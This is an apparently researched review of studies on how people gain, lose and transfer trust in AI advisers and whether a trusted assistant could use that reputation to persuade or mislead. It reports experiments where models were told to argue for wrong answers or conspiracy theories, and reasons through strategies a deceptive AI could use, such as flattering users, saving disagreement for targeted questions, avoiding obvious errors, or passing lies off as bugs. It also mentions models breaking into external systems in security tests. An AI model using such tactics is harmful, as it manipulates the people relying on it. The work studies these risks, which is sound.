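In Experiment 4, adults recruited online all received feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, whom the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. A helpful record raised GPT-5's success rate in the last conversation to 90%, from 55% with a mixed record. Human advisers succeeded 51% of the time with a helpful record and 45% with a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

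People may still give other people credit for being right, but the human advisers here were amateurs who often didn't understand the answers they were defending. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that the helium in the balloon "makes it defy gravity". Someone who hears this and then learns that the balloon does move forward has good reason to think that her adviser was right by luck.

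The ratings fit this explanation. Participants thought that the helpful humans and the helpful AI had made similarly few wrong statements, but they rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the humans). An accountant who can explain why a deduction applies might benefit from a good record as much as GPT-5 did. Another possible explanation is that people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so treat a machine's past answers as better evidence about its next one.

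*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) recounts the best-known result on trust in people and machines, a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people rely less on an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment, and called it algorithm appreciation. Both tendencies appear in Experiment 4. Participants were more willing to follow the AI than a human from the first conversation, but the AI lost about 19 points when it was wrong half the time, while human advisers lost only about five.

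### Mistakes and lies

After the conversations in Experiment 1, participants rated how likely the adviser was to have made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. The average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 for the unhelpful AI, and both were 4.9 for the mixed AI. In every case, the researchers had in fact told the AI what to argue. Without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 rated the AI that was always wrong as less likely to have made errors than the one that was wrong half the time.

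These people's suspicion was strong, at 5.9 out of 7, and they could believe both explanations at once. But the record contained better evidence of deceit than they seem to have recognised. An honest adviser that was right 80% of the time would get four questions in a row wrong only once in 625 attempts. Even an adviser that guessed between the two options would do so once in 16, while one determined to mislead would do so every time.

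Whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a lie should change what a person does next. If she thinks her assistant is bad at physics, she might sensibly keep asking it about voting laws, but if she thinks it lied to her about physics, she should stop asking it about anything. Someone who can't tell which it was will probably respond more mildly than a lie deserves. This helps a dishonest adviser in the same way as a low chance of detection, because people may notice that an answer was wrong without ever treating it as a lie.

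### Judging an adviser without feedback

Earlier experiments suggested that people can judge advisers reasonably well without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion but form views of an adviser quickly. In one of these studies, as Jones and colleagues describe it, participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and then saw an adviser's estimate. They could tell good advisers from bad ones although nobody gave them the answers. An adviser who suggested 1450 was obviously ignorant, one who suggested somewhere between 1100 and 2020 was obviously unsure, and anyone who half remembered the date could recognise 1778 as close.

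Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, removed most such clues. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which had more. They then heard an adviser's recorded opinion, accompanied by a photograph of the supposed speaker. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%, and each participant heard from every adviser about a hundred times. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on participants' decisions.

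A person can learn this much from how often an adviser agrees with her. Suppose that she is right with probability a, that the adviser is right with probability b, and that their mistakes are independent. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If she is right 71% of the time, she will agree with the better adviser on 63% of questions and with the worse one on 54%. She can better tell which adviser is more accurate by giving more weight to the questions she feels sure about, because an adviser who disagrees with her on those is more likely to be wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung found that a simple model using this rule reproduced the main patterns in their data.

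This also helps to explain why participants in Experiments 2 and 3 learned so little. If a is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever b is, so agreement reveals nothing about the adviser. Jones and colleagues had chosen the early questions in Experiment 2 so that participants were right about exactly half of them and felt very confident about all of them, and had fixed the rate of agreement at one half. Those participants had almost no way to judge the AI except by the plausibility of what it wrote, and a chatbot, unlike a recorded voice saying "left", can make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

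Real users will often be better able to judge an adviser. Someone who knows a fair amount about taxes could learn how good her assistant's tax advice is, even if nobody ever audits her. She would learn much less about its medical advice if her own medical opinions were no better than guesses.

Another weakness of the method is that an adviser may share a person's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, and agreed slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Agreement from this adviser should therefore have made participants a little less confident. Without feedback, participants said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their trust ratings. Accuracy did influence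 their decisions, but less than agreement did.

In everyday life, people can also choose whom to ask. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments in which participants got to know several advisers and then picked one. Participants who received feedback overwhelmingly preferred an accurate adviser to an agreeable one. Those who didn't could still distinguish accurate from inaccurate advice to some extent, but they leaned towards advisers who agreed with them, and individuals differed widely. If people choose AI assistants the same way, companies whose users rarely find out whether advice was good will face pressure to build assistants that agree with those users.

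### Trust in an AI that misleads people

Feedback is rare in ordinary conversations about politics or history, so an AI could mislead people without giving them a reason to trust it less. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 27% of the AI's claims in favour of the theories as false.

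Participants also rated their general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT from 1 to 7. This trust rose by 0.52 among people whom the AI had argued into a theory and by 0.37 among people whom it had argued out of one. The gap is small, about 0.09 standard deviations, and in the second study a gap of the same size could have been due to chance. Its direction is also uncertain, because in the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, trust was slightly higher among people whom the AI had argued *out* of a theory. The first study does show that the AI lost no trust by spreading falsehoods, at least while nobody had pointed them out.

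Those participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as slightly stronger than the honest one's (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and thought the two about equally unbiased. They also found the misleading AI less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they half believed, so an AI that supported the theory was partly agreeing with them, while one that attacked it had to challenge their judgment.

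After taking these measurements, the researchers told participants that the AI might have deceived them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. People who had just learned that one chatbot had misled them were apparently still willing to learn from another. The warning probably caused part of the fall by giving them a reason to discard what the first chatbot had told them, but that alone would only have returned belief to its starting level.

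In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more at the outset were easier to persuade in either direction, as the reputation argument would predict. But people who used AI often were harder to persuade, which complicates the argument. The gap in belief between the two groups grew by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of extra trust and shrank by 4.2 points for each standard deviation of extra use. These are correlations, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. Still, if using AI for years mainly made people more trusting and therefore more persuadable, we would expect frequent users to be the easiest to persuade.

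### Flattery

If people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, a sycophantic AI could gain their trust just by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model trusted its competence and integrity more than others trusted a less flattering model. Flattery seems to persuade people that an AI has good motives, even though it is even weaker evidence of them than a record of correct answers.

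But more flattery does not always produce more trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one version designed to be objective and two designed to be sycophantic. Participants trusted the ordinary chatbot most, rating it 4.26 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for the objective version. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, which may be why adding more sycophancy didn't increase trust. A company that made its assistant more objective might therefore lose some of its users' trust, even if the advice improved.

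Users who notice the flattery sometimes object. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT users write about the chatbot, quotes one who complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." But only about 1.3% of the discussions in the study mentioned sycophancy causing a problem with trust. That figure is hard to interpret because users who don't notice the flattery won't complain about it.

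Flattery may also help an AI win an argument. Across all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high if the AI's first message complimented them. The analysis adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation, but flattery was not assigned at random, so the AI may have complimented people who already seemed likely to agree. Flattery isn't essential, since GPT-5 persuaded most people in comparable conversations while flattering only 8% of them, against 40% for GPT-4.5.

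An AI adviser that always agrees with a user can't change her mind, so one that relied on flattery to persuade her would have to disagree occasionally. It could save its disagreements for the questions on which it aimed to change her mind. If she had taken its usual agreement as a sign of good judgment, she would have reason to take a rare disagreement seriously.

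## How fast trust is gained and lost

A user who gets a wrong answer from an assistant may lose a little trust in it or nearly all, depending on whether she thinks the assistant made a mistake or lied to her.

### Two readings of one failure

Suppose a user judges her assistant only by counting how often it is right. At the start she considers every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s good answers and f bad ones, she should put the probability that the next answer is good at

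(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

Suppose a user estimates the chance that an assistant's next answer will be good by adding one to the number of good answers so far and dividing by the total number of answers plus two. After twenty good answers in a row, the estimate is 21/22, or about 0.955. If the next answer is bad, it falls to 21/23, or about 0.913, and the user would have little reason to use the assistant any differently.

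Even this user loses trust faster than she gains it. A good twenty-first answer would have raised her estimate by 0.002, but the bad one lowers it by 0.042, and she needs 21 more good answers to get back to 0.955. At the beginning, a single answer could move her estimate equally far in either direction, from 0.5 up to 0.67 or down to 0.33. The asymmetry develops because her estimate has almost no room to rise once the adviser has a nearly perfect record.

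Another user might wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. His assistant recommends a badly overpriced insurance policy, and he learns that the insurer pays the assistant's operator a commission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he was 98% sure the assistant was unbiased. He thinks an unbiased assistant would recommend such a bad policy 1% of the time by mistake, and a biased one would always recommend it. By Bayes' rule, his confidence that it is unbiased falls to about 33%, and a second recommendation like this would lower it to about 0.5%. Twenty good answers about recipes and grammar wouldn't change this, because a biased assistant would have given him those too, so he may sensibly keep asking it about recipes.

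A persuader who gets caught would therefore want the failure to look like incompetence. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which participants watched a job candidate respond to an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return for a previous employer. Participants trusted her more if she apologised when accused of incompetence, but more if she denied the accusation when it was dishonesty. AI systems make many honest mistakes, so a company whose assistant had deliberately misled people could apologise for a bug and be believed.

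### Slow to build and quick to lose

The asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, proposed it after research on nuclear power, in which people reported that negative events affected their trust much more than positive ones. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, suggest that the effect of news depends both on whether it is good or bad and on how much people already trust the industry.

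These surveys don't show that people overreact to bad news, because good and bad events are rarely equally strong evidence. An accident at a nuclear plant is strong evidence about how well its managers run it, while a month without one is roughly what everyone expected. The user who counted her assistant's answers would have shown the same asymmetry just by doing the arithmetic. People's stated trust may also differ from how they act.

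Sales on eBay, the online marketplace, come closer to measuring behaviour. The University of Michigan's *Reputation valuable for eBay sellers* describes an experiment with vintage postcards in which buyers were willing to pay 7.6% more to a seller with a solidly positive reputation. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed sellers over time and found that a typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Over ten weeks, sales would grow by 63% at the first rate and fall by 57% at the second.

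Further negative ratings hurt much less than the first and arrived 25% faster. One explanation is that sellers who have lost a perfect record have less to protect, so they take less care. Another is that buyers complain more readily about a seller someone else has already criticised. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving eBay than over their careers as a whole. This fits the theory that people cheat when they have no future business to lose, although bad ratings could also have driven the sellers out.

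eBay ratings are public, so the sellers' losses came mostly from strangers who had read about someone else's bad experience. If an assistant gives one user bad advice about her pension, nobody else's trust in it changes unless she tells people. The eBay figures are therefore a better guide to how much an AI company might lose from a public scandal than to how much it loses from one bad answer.

### Recovery after a lie

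Whether lost trust comes back depends on how it was lost. Schweitzer and colleagues tested this with 262 people, most of them aged 19 to 22, who played seven rounds of a game with a partner they believed was real. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

The researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Before those first two rounds, half the participants received handwritten notes promising to return $12, so the partner had also lied to them. Before the third round, participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 from then on, an apology, both, or neither.

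Each column of the table shows how much one kind of message, on its own, changed the probability that a participant passed the money, in percentage points compared with receiving no messages. The figures come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the participants' choices, and the last row is the model's projection.

| Round | Lies in rounds 1 and 2 | Promise before round 3 | Apology before round 3 |
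|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +6 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +7 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +4 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +2 |
| Long run | −37 | 0 | +2 |

In round 3, participants were equally wary of a partner who had lied and one who had taken their money without saying anything. Later, participants started to trust the silent partner again, but many still distrusted the liar. The lies therefore made trust much slower to return, though they did not deepen the initial loss. The model projects that trust in the liar would never fully recover.

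If the partner had not lied, a promise restored trust quickly, though good behaviour alone also restored it within a few rounds. After lies, a promise increased how often participants passed money in round 3 by only about 7 points. Promises also affected participants' stated trust more than their eventual behaviour. In a final survey, participants who had not been lied to rated the partner's trustworthiness at 4.8 out of 7 if they had received a promise and 3.5 if they hadn't, even though the two groups had ended up passing money about equally often.

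The apology had no detectable effect, but this was a weak test of apologies. The apology was for taking too much money, and it did not mention the lies or include an offer to return any of the money. The researchers also ran the groups that received only an apology at a different time from the others, so those participants may have differed in other ways.

Lies also worked at first. In round 2, participants who had received the false notes were 35 points more likely to pass the money, so more of them had trusted the partner and been let down. Some of the lasting damage may have come from that experience rather than from the lie itself.

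The partner in this game cheated from the start, whereas the AI in the reputation argument gives good advice for two years before misleading its user. It is unclear whether the good years would reduce her loss of trust. They should if she judges the AI by its overall record, because one failure in several hundred answers barely changes that record. But Schweitzer and colleagues cite a theory that a breach of trust does more harm in an established relationship than in a new one. On that view, the woman who had relied on her assistant for advice about a mole and a job offer would react more strongly to a lie than someone who had installed it last week.

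The design also made trust easier to recover than it would usually be. Participants who kept their $6 still learned what the partner would have returned, so they could see someone they distrusted behave well. A person who deletes an assistant doesn't see the good advice it would have given her later, so she may never learn that she was wrong to distrust it. Someone who trusts a bad adviser keeps using it and may eventually notice that its advice is bad. Lost trust could therefore last longer than misplaced trust, even if people weighed good and bad evidence equally.

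### Mistakes by machines

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) cite evidence that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes more readily if it can learn, which is an exception to algorithm aversion. This could matter a great deal for AI assistants, because companies replace the models behind them every few months. A company can tell users, often truthfully, that a new version has fixed the problem. But if the company had its assistant give bad advice deliberately, making the assistant more accurate doesn't change the company's motives.

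In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5's success rate rose by 16 points, to 90%, after four right answers and fell by 19 points after two right and two wrong. If each kind of answer had a fixed effect, a right one would have added about 4 points and a wrong one would have subtracted about 13 or 14. A wrong answer would then have roughly three times the effect of a right one, a much smaller ratio than the 21 to 1 for the user who had already received twenty good answers. This calculation is crude because the groups were small and a success rate of 90% can't rise much further.

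In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) followed trust over a longer series of answers. They asked 205 people to rate their trust in AI answers and the accompanying explanations on a scale of 1 to 7. Although most of the explanations supported wrong answers, average trust fell only from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end.

Runs of good or bad explanations seemed to matter much more. Participants' average trust in the next answer fell from 4.1 after they had spotted one misleading explanation to nearly 2.0 after they had spotted ten in a row. With good explanations, it rose from 4.2 after one to above 5.8 after ten. The correlation between run length and later trust was −0.28 for bad runs and +0.32 for good ones, so there was little sign that trust fell faster than it rose.

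These correlations may exaggerate how much anyone's trust changed, because the researchers counted a misleading explanation as spotted if the participant rated their trust in it at 3 or below. If half the participants gave every answer a 2 and the other half gave every answer a 6, nobody's trust would change, but a long run of low ratings would still be followed by a 2 and a long run of high ratings by a 6.

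Another analysis by the researchers avoids this problem by using what participants actually saw. Ratings were 0.37 points higher when the current explanation was honest than when it was misleading, but the honesty of the previous explanation changed ratings by only 0.01 points. Participants seem to have judged each explanation almost independently of the previous one, which would help a persuader who misleads them occasionally. Their general trust in AI also hardly changed, even though most of the explanations in the series were misleading. About 10% of participants moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" over the study, while about 11% moved the other way.

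People also react more strongly to some failures than to others. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study that found people expect AI to struggle with the same things they do. They therefore conclude too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice AI, users reacted differently to equally uninformative answers depending on how human the answers seemed.

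An assistant that miscounts the letters in a word may lose more trust than one that gets the effects of compulsory voting wrong, because anyone can count letters and most people find political science hard. A user who reacts this way would lose trust more slowly over mistakes that could change her vote than over silly ones. A hostile AI could keep her trust by never making silly mistakes, and its skill at hard problems would earn it more trust than it deserved.

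### Public failures

Some AI failures are public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In 2026, models from several companies entered external computer systems during security tests.

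A user could reasonably blame a different party for each of these events. A company caused the flattery by the way it trained its product. If xAI's account is right, a person who interfered with Grok caused its claims. In the break-ins, the models themselves did something nobody had intended. A user who blames a careless company may still trust the model's arithmetic, but one who thinks the model pursues its tasks recklessly has a reason to doubt it on anything important.

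Such events can serve as natural experiments, because they change what people know about an AI without researchers having to mislead them. A good study would follow the same people before and after, compare them with users of an assistant that had not failed, and measure how often each group took its assistant's advice. The total number of users would be a much worse measure. If an assistant gaining 4 million users a month loses 2 million to a scandal, its total still rises by 2 million that month. The total would also include people who keep using the assistant for spreadsheets but stop believing what it tells them about politics.

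The GPT-4o episode would be hard to interpret even with good data. Flattery can increase trust, so users may have trusted ChatGPT more while the fault lasted. A fall in trust afterwards could mean that news of the fault had put them off, or only that they missed the flattery.

Grok's claims about South Africa became news largely because they appeared in answers to questions about baseball or software, where users could hardly miss them. If it had made the same claims only to people who asked about South African politics, far fewer of them would have realised that anything was wrong. Public failures are therefore a biased sample, made up of the cases that were easy to notice. Even a severe loss of trust after one of them would be weak evidence of what a more careful persuader risks.

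### Whose reputation suffers

When one AI fails, people may think less of that model, of the company behind it, or of AI in general. In 13 experiments with 3,724 people, Longoni and colleagues studied how far the damage spreads. In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong for the state of Kentucky. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

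A later experiment added a brand to the comparison. Participants read about an algorithm, a person or a brand that miscalculated unemployment benefits, then rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail similarly. The ratings were 5.1 for another algorithm, 4.5 for another person and 4.2 for another brand. Longoni and colleagues call this stronger tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms "algorithmic transference".

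The researchers attribute this to how similar people think algorithms are. Participants agreed more strongly that algorithms doing this kind of work were similar to one another (5.6 out of 7) than that people doing it were (4.5). When participants were told that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, their rating of how likely another algorithm was to fail dropped from 5.3 to 4.6, close to the rating for a person. In a separate experiment, it dropped from 5.4 to 4.3 when a human would make the final decision.

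In the main experiments every participant read about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect a belief that algorithms generally make more mistakes. But the gap remained when the researchers told participants how often such calculations were wrong, and it nearly disappeared when they described the algorithms as different, which that belief would not explain. A bigger limitation is that the experiments used anonymous government systems. Someone who uses two AI assistants every day knows them by name and may have firm views on how they differ.

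It is also reasonable, to some extent, for people's trust in one AI system to affect their trust in others. AI companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, and many products run on the same few models. If one assistant is found to have misled people in a way its developer missed, that is some evidence that others could do the same.

The reputation of the company responsible may suffer fairly little. Longoni and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. A company that slanted its assistant would then have good reason to blame the AI, even if this made people more suspicious of its competitors' products.

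This makes the threat of losing trust a weaker deterrent. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the market, and a scandal at one of them reduces trust in all five assistants equally. The guilty company bears only a fifth of the total loss, and its users gain nothing by switching. If users can tell the companies apart, they leave the guilty one for its rivals, so it bears much more of the loss. Honest companies therefore have a strong interest in showing that they are different, and the experiment on contractors suggests that people will listen.

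*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) shows how a bad reputation can outlast the people who earned it. In this theory, customers know only part of each person's record, so they also judge him by his group's past behavior. Some members of the group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who stay honest only if it benefits them. A customer can give a member either an important task, which is valuable if he is honest but harmful if he cheats, or a minor task, where cheating matters less.

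Suppose an important task is worth 10 to the customer if the member is honest and −13 if he cheats, while a minor task is worth 3 if he is honest and 1 if he cheats. With these invented numbers, the important task is the better choice only when the customer thinks the chance of honesty is above two-thirds. If she thinks it is 80%, she offers important tasks, and opportunists have a valuable reputation to protect. If she thinks it is 50%, she offers minor ones, and they have much less reason to stay honest.

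Tirole then imagines that cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period and the opportunists cheat. Because their records now count against them, they have little to gain from reforming and continue to cheat. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers can't tell them from the older members and suspect them too. Honesty then earns a newcomer almost nothing, so even one who would have stayed honest in a trusted group cheats, and the next newcomers face the same suspicion. If members are replaced slowly enough, the group stays corrupt long after the original cheats have left. A brief crackdown doesn't help, because customers need to see several honest periods before they trust the group again. Tirole presents this last result as an example and does not claim that it holds in general.

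A small AI company that entered the market after a scandal could be in the newcomer's position. If people asked its assistant only trivial questions, the company would earn little from making the assistant trustworthy on serious ones, so it might not spend much on doing so. A group's reputation matters less when outsiders know more about each member, so the theory applies less well to the largest companies, which journalists, researchers and millions of users watch closely.

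## Whether trust strengthens a message and carries over to other subjects

An assistant could earn and keep a user's trust without becoming much more persuasive. Its reputation helps it persuade her only if she accepts an argument more readily because she trusts its source. If the argument is about compulsory voting, the trust she formed over questions about taxes and a mole must also extend to politics. Psychologists have studied trusted sources for more than 70 years, but they know much less about how trust extends from one subject to another.

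### The same words from different sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale students read articles on four controversial topics. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, which the researchers varied while keeping the text the same. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students thought it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

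The table gives the share of cases in which a reader moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a reader moved away from it. It covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

| When the students answered | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after reading | 23% | 7% |
| Four weeks later | 12% | 14% |

Students did about equally well on a factual quiz whichever source they saw, so the source affected what they accepted but not what they learned. Hovland and Weiss thought the gap closed because readers of a distrusted source had learned its arguments but resisted them, then stopped connecting the arguments with the source as weeks passed. The source's effect also varied by topic. Oppenheimer was far more persuasive than *Pravda* on submarines, but a movie-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine on the future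 of cinemas.

Later experiments found a similar pattern. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 samples totaling about 4,500 people. Credible sources were more persuasive than noncredible ones by 0.35 standard deviations just after the message, and by 0.21 at a follow-up about two weeks later on average. The effect was largest among people who had no existing opinion and knew little about the subject, but among them it also faded quickly. An assistant's reputation might therefore help it a lot on compulsory voting, which many people have never thought about, and less on abortion.

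A credible source's advantage may fade less for an assistant than for a magazine article, because a regular user rarely has time to forget the source. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which the meta-analysis includes, the gap in persuasion between credible and noncredible sources began at 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later it was 0.75 among people whom the researchers reminded of the source and 0.02 among the rest. In a much smaller 1972 experiment, the gap after seven weeks was 1.11 when people had seen the source's name 22 times and 0.14 when they had seen it twice. Someone who consults her assistant on the morning of an election is reminded of the source shortly before she votes.

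*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and concluded that credible sources generally persuade more, but that credibility is a liability under some conditions. Its effect can depend on the listener's initial opinion, as *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) found. That paper interpreted its results with the theory that people respond to their own thoughts about a message as well as to its content. Someone who already leans towards a position may think up more arguments for it when its advocate seems weak than when she trusts the advocate to make the case.

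Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found another exception. When people judged their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, a less credible source produced more favourable attitudes. A person who follows a dubious adviser may conclude that she must agree with the advice, but if she follows a respected one, she can attribute her compliance to the adviser. A user might likewise vote as her trusted AI assistant suggests without becoming convinced. That would still be persuasion, since it changes what she does, but the effect might last only as long as she keeps asking the assistant for advice.

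### Suspicion of a chatbot's politics

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested source credibility with an AI that could argue back. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as the view that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

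Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version also described the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. This account could be truthful for either party because Altman has given money to Democrats and to Donald Trump's inauguration.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people got no warning, and by 0.86 points, 28% less, when they got the strongest warning. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased and are not definitive sources of truth made no detectable difference. People seem to have discounted the chatbot only when they had reason to think it was biased against their own side.

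Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. If suspicion makes people argue back, trust may work partly by making them less likely to argue. But the chatbot kept 72% of its usual effect under the strongest warning, so a good reputation was not necessary for much of its persuasive power. The warning was one paragraph about training data, though, which probably creates less distrust than catching an assistant in a lie would.

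People who already trusted AI chatbots to give reliable information were not detectably more resistant to the warning. But general trust in chatbots is different from trust built over two years of good advice from one assistant, and DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't measure whether participants had that kind of experience with ChatGPT.

These experiments mostly show that distrust weakens a message. The reputation argument also requires that a trusted source persuade better than an unfamiliar one. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison, and they attributed the gap between trusted and distrusted sources mainly to people rejecting the distrusted ones. If they were right, an unfamiliar chatbot that nobody has reason to distrust may already have most of the persuasive advantage of a trusted source.

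Jones and colleagues found a similar result with one-line hints: a bad record made people much less willing to take them, but a good record did not make people more willing. However, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, though this was a correlation. The evidence for the second premise is therefore good when it compares trust with distrust, but limited when it compares strong trust with the moderate trust that most people have in a new chatbot.

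### Trust between language models

An ideal experiment would give people different histories with an adviser and then show them all the same argument. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with AI systems in place of people, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each talked to a copy of itself.

One copy tried to change the other's answers to 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 questions about which of two politicians had done more good. The researchers generated one challenge for each question and reused it word for word. Before the challenge, the two copies sometimes had three rounds of friendly conversation, or the target received a prewritten friendly conversation. In other versions, the target's instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration.

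Without trust-building, the challenges changed between 36% and 78% of the yes-or-no answers, depending on the model. Every method of building trust made the same arguments significantly more persuasive, though none of the methods related to the question.

This experiment clearly shows that a relationship can strengthen a message, but it is weak evidence about people. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model that is given a description of a trusted colleague may defer to that colleague because it treats the description as an instruction. Models also tend to agree too readily, and a friendly conversation may increase this tendency. Being wrong had no consequences for the models. The persuader also had no history of being right, so the experiment tested the effect of rapport rather than of a track record.

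Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire on trust. The methods that most increased a model's reported trust differed from those that made it easiest to persuade, and some correlations between reported trust and persuasion were strongly negative. People's trust ratings can also differ from how much they rely on a source, but a model's answers are even harder to interpret. The results matter more directly for AI agents that take advice from other agents, since a hostile agent might gain influence with three friendly messages and no track record.

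### From one subject to another

The third premise is that trust earned where people can check advice carries over to subjects where they can't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied carry-over among 240 people who used one AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to fix its accuracy on each task.

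Participants' trust in the AI partly carried over when the task changed. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose one user finishes a tax return believing that their assistant is right 95% of the time, and another finishes believing that theirs is right 65% of the time. At that rate, their expectations on a new subject would differ by 9 to 12 points. Everyone saw the same accuracy on a given task, so part of this link may come from people who are optimistic about AI whatever they experience.

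Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to reset their beliefs for each task. That would be right if skill at one task revealed nothing about skill at another, but AI systems that are good at one thing are often good at others. If accuracy on the two subjects has the same average and spread across AI systems, and a correlation of ρ, the best simple estimate is

expected accuracy on the new subject = average + ρ × (accuracy on the old subject − average)

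If the correlation between accuracy in one subject and accuracy in another is 0.35, a user should carry over 3.5 points in every 10, which is about what the participants did. Nobody has measured this correlation for tax advice and advice about voting laws, and "accuracy" is hard to define for advice about voting laws.

Participants also revised their estimates at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies. A mistaken first impression will therefore fade slowly where users get feedback. They get almost no feedback on politics, so confidence they formed on other subjects could last for years. That confidence would also affect their behavior, because participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its answers.

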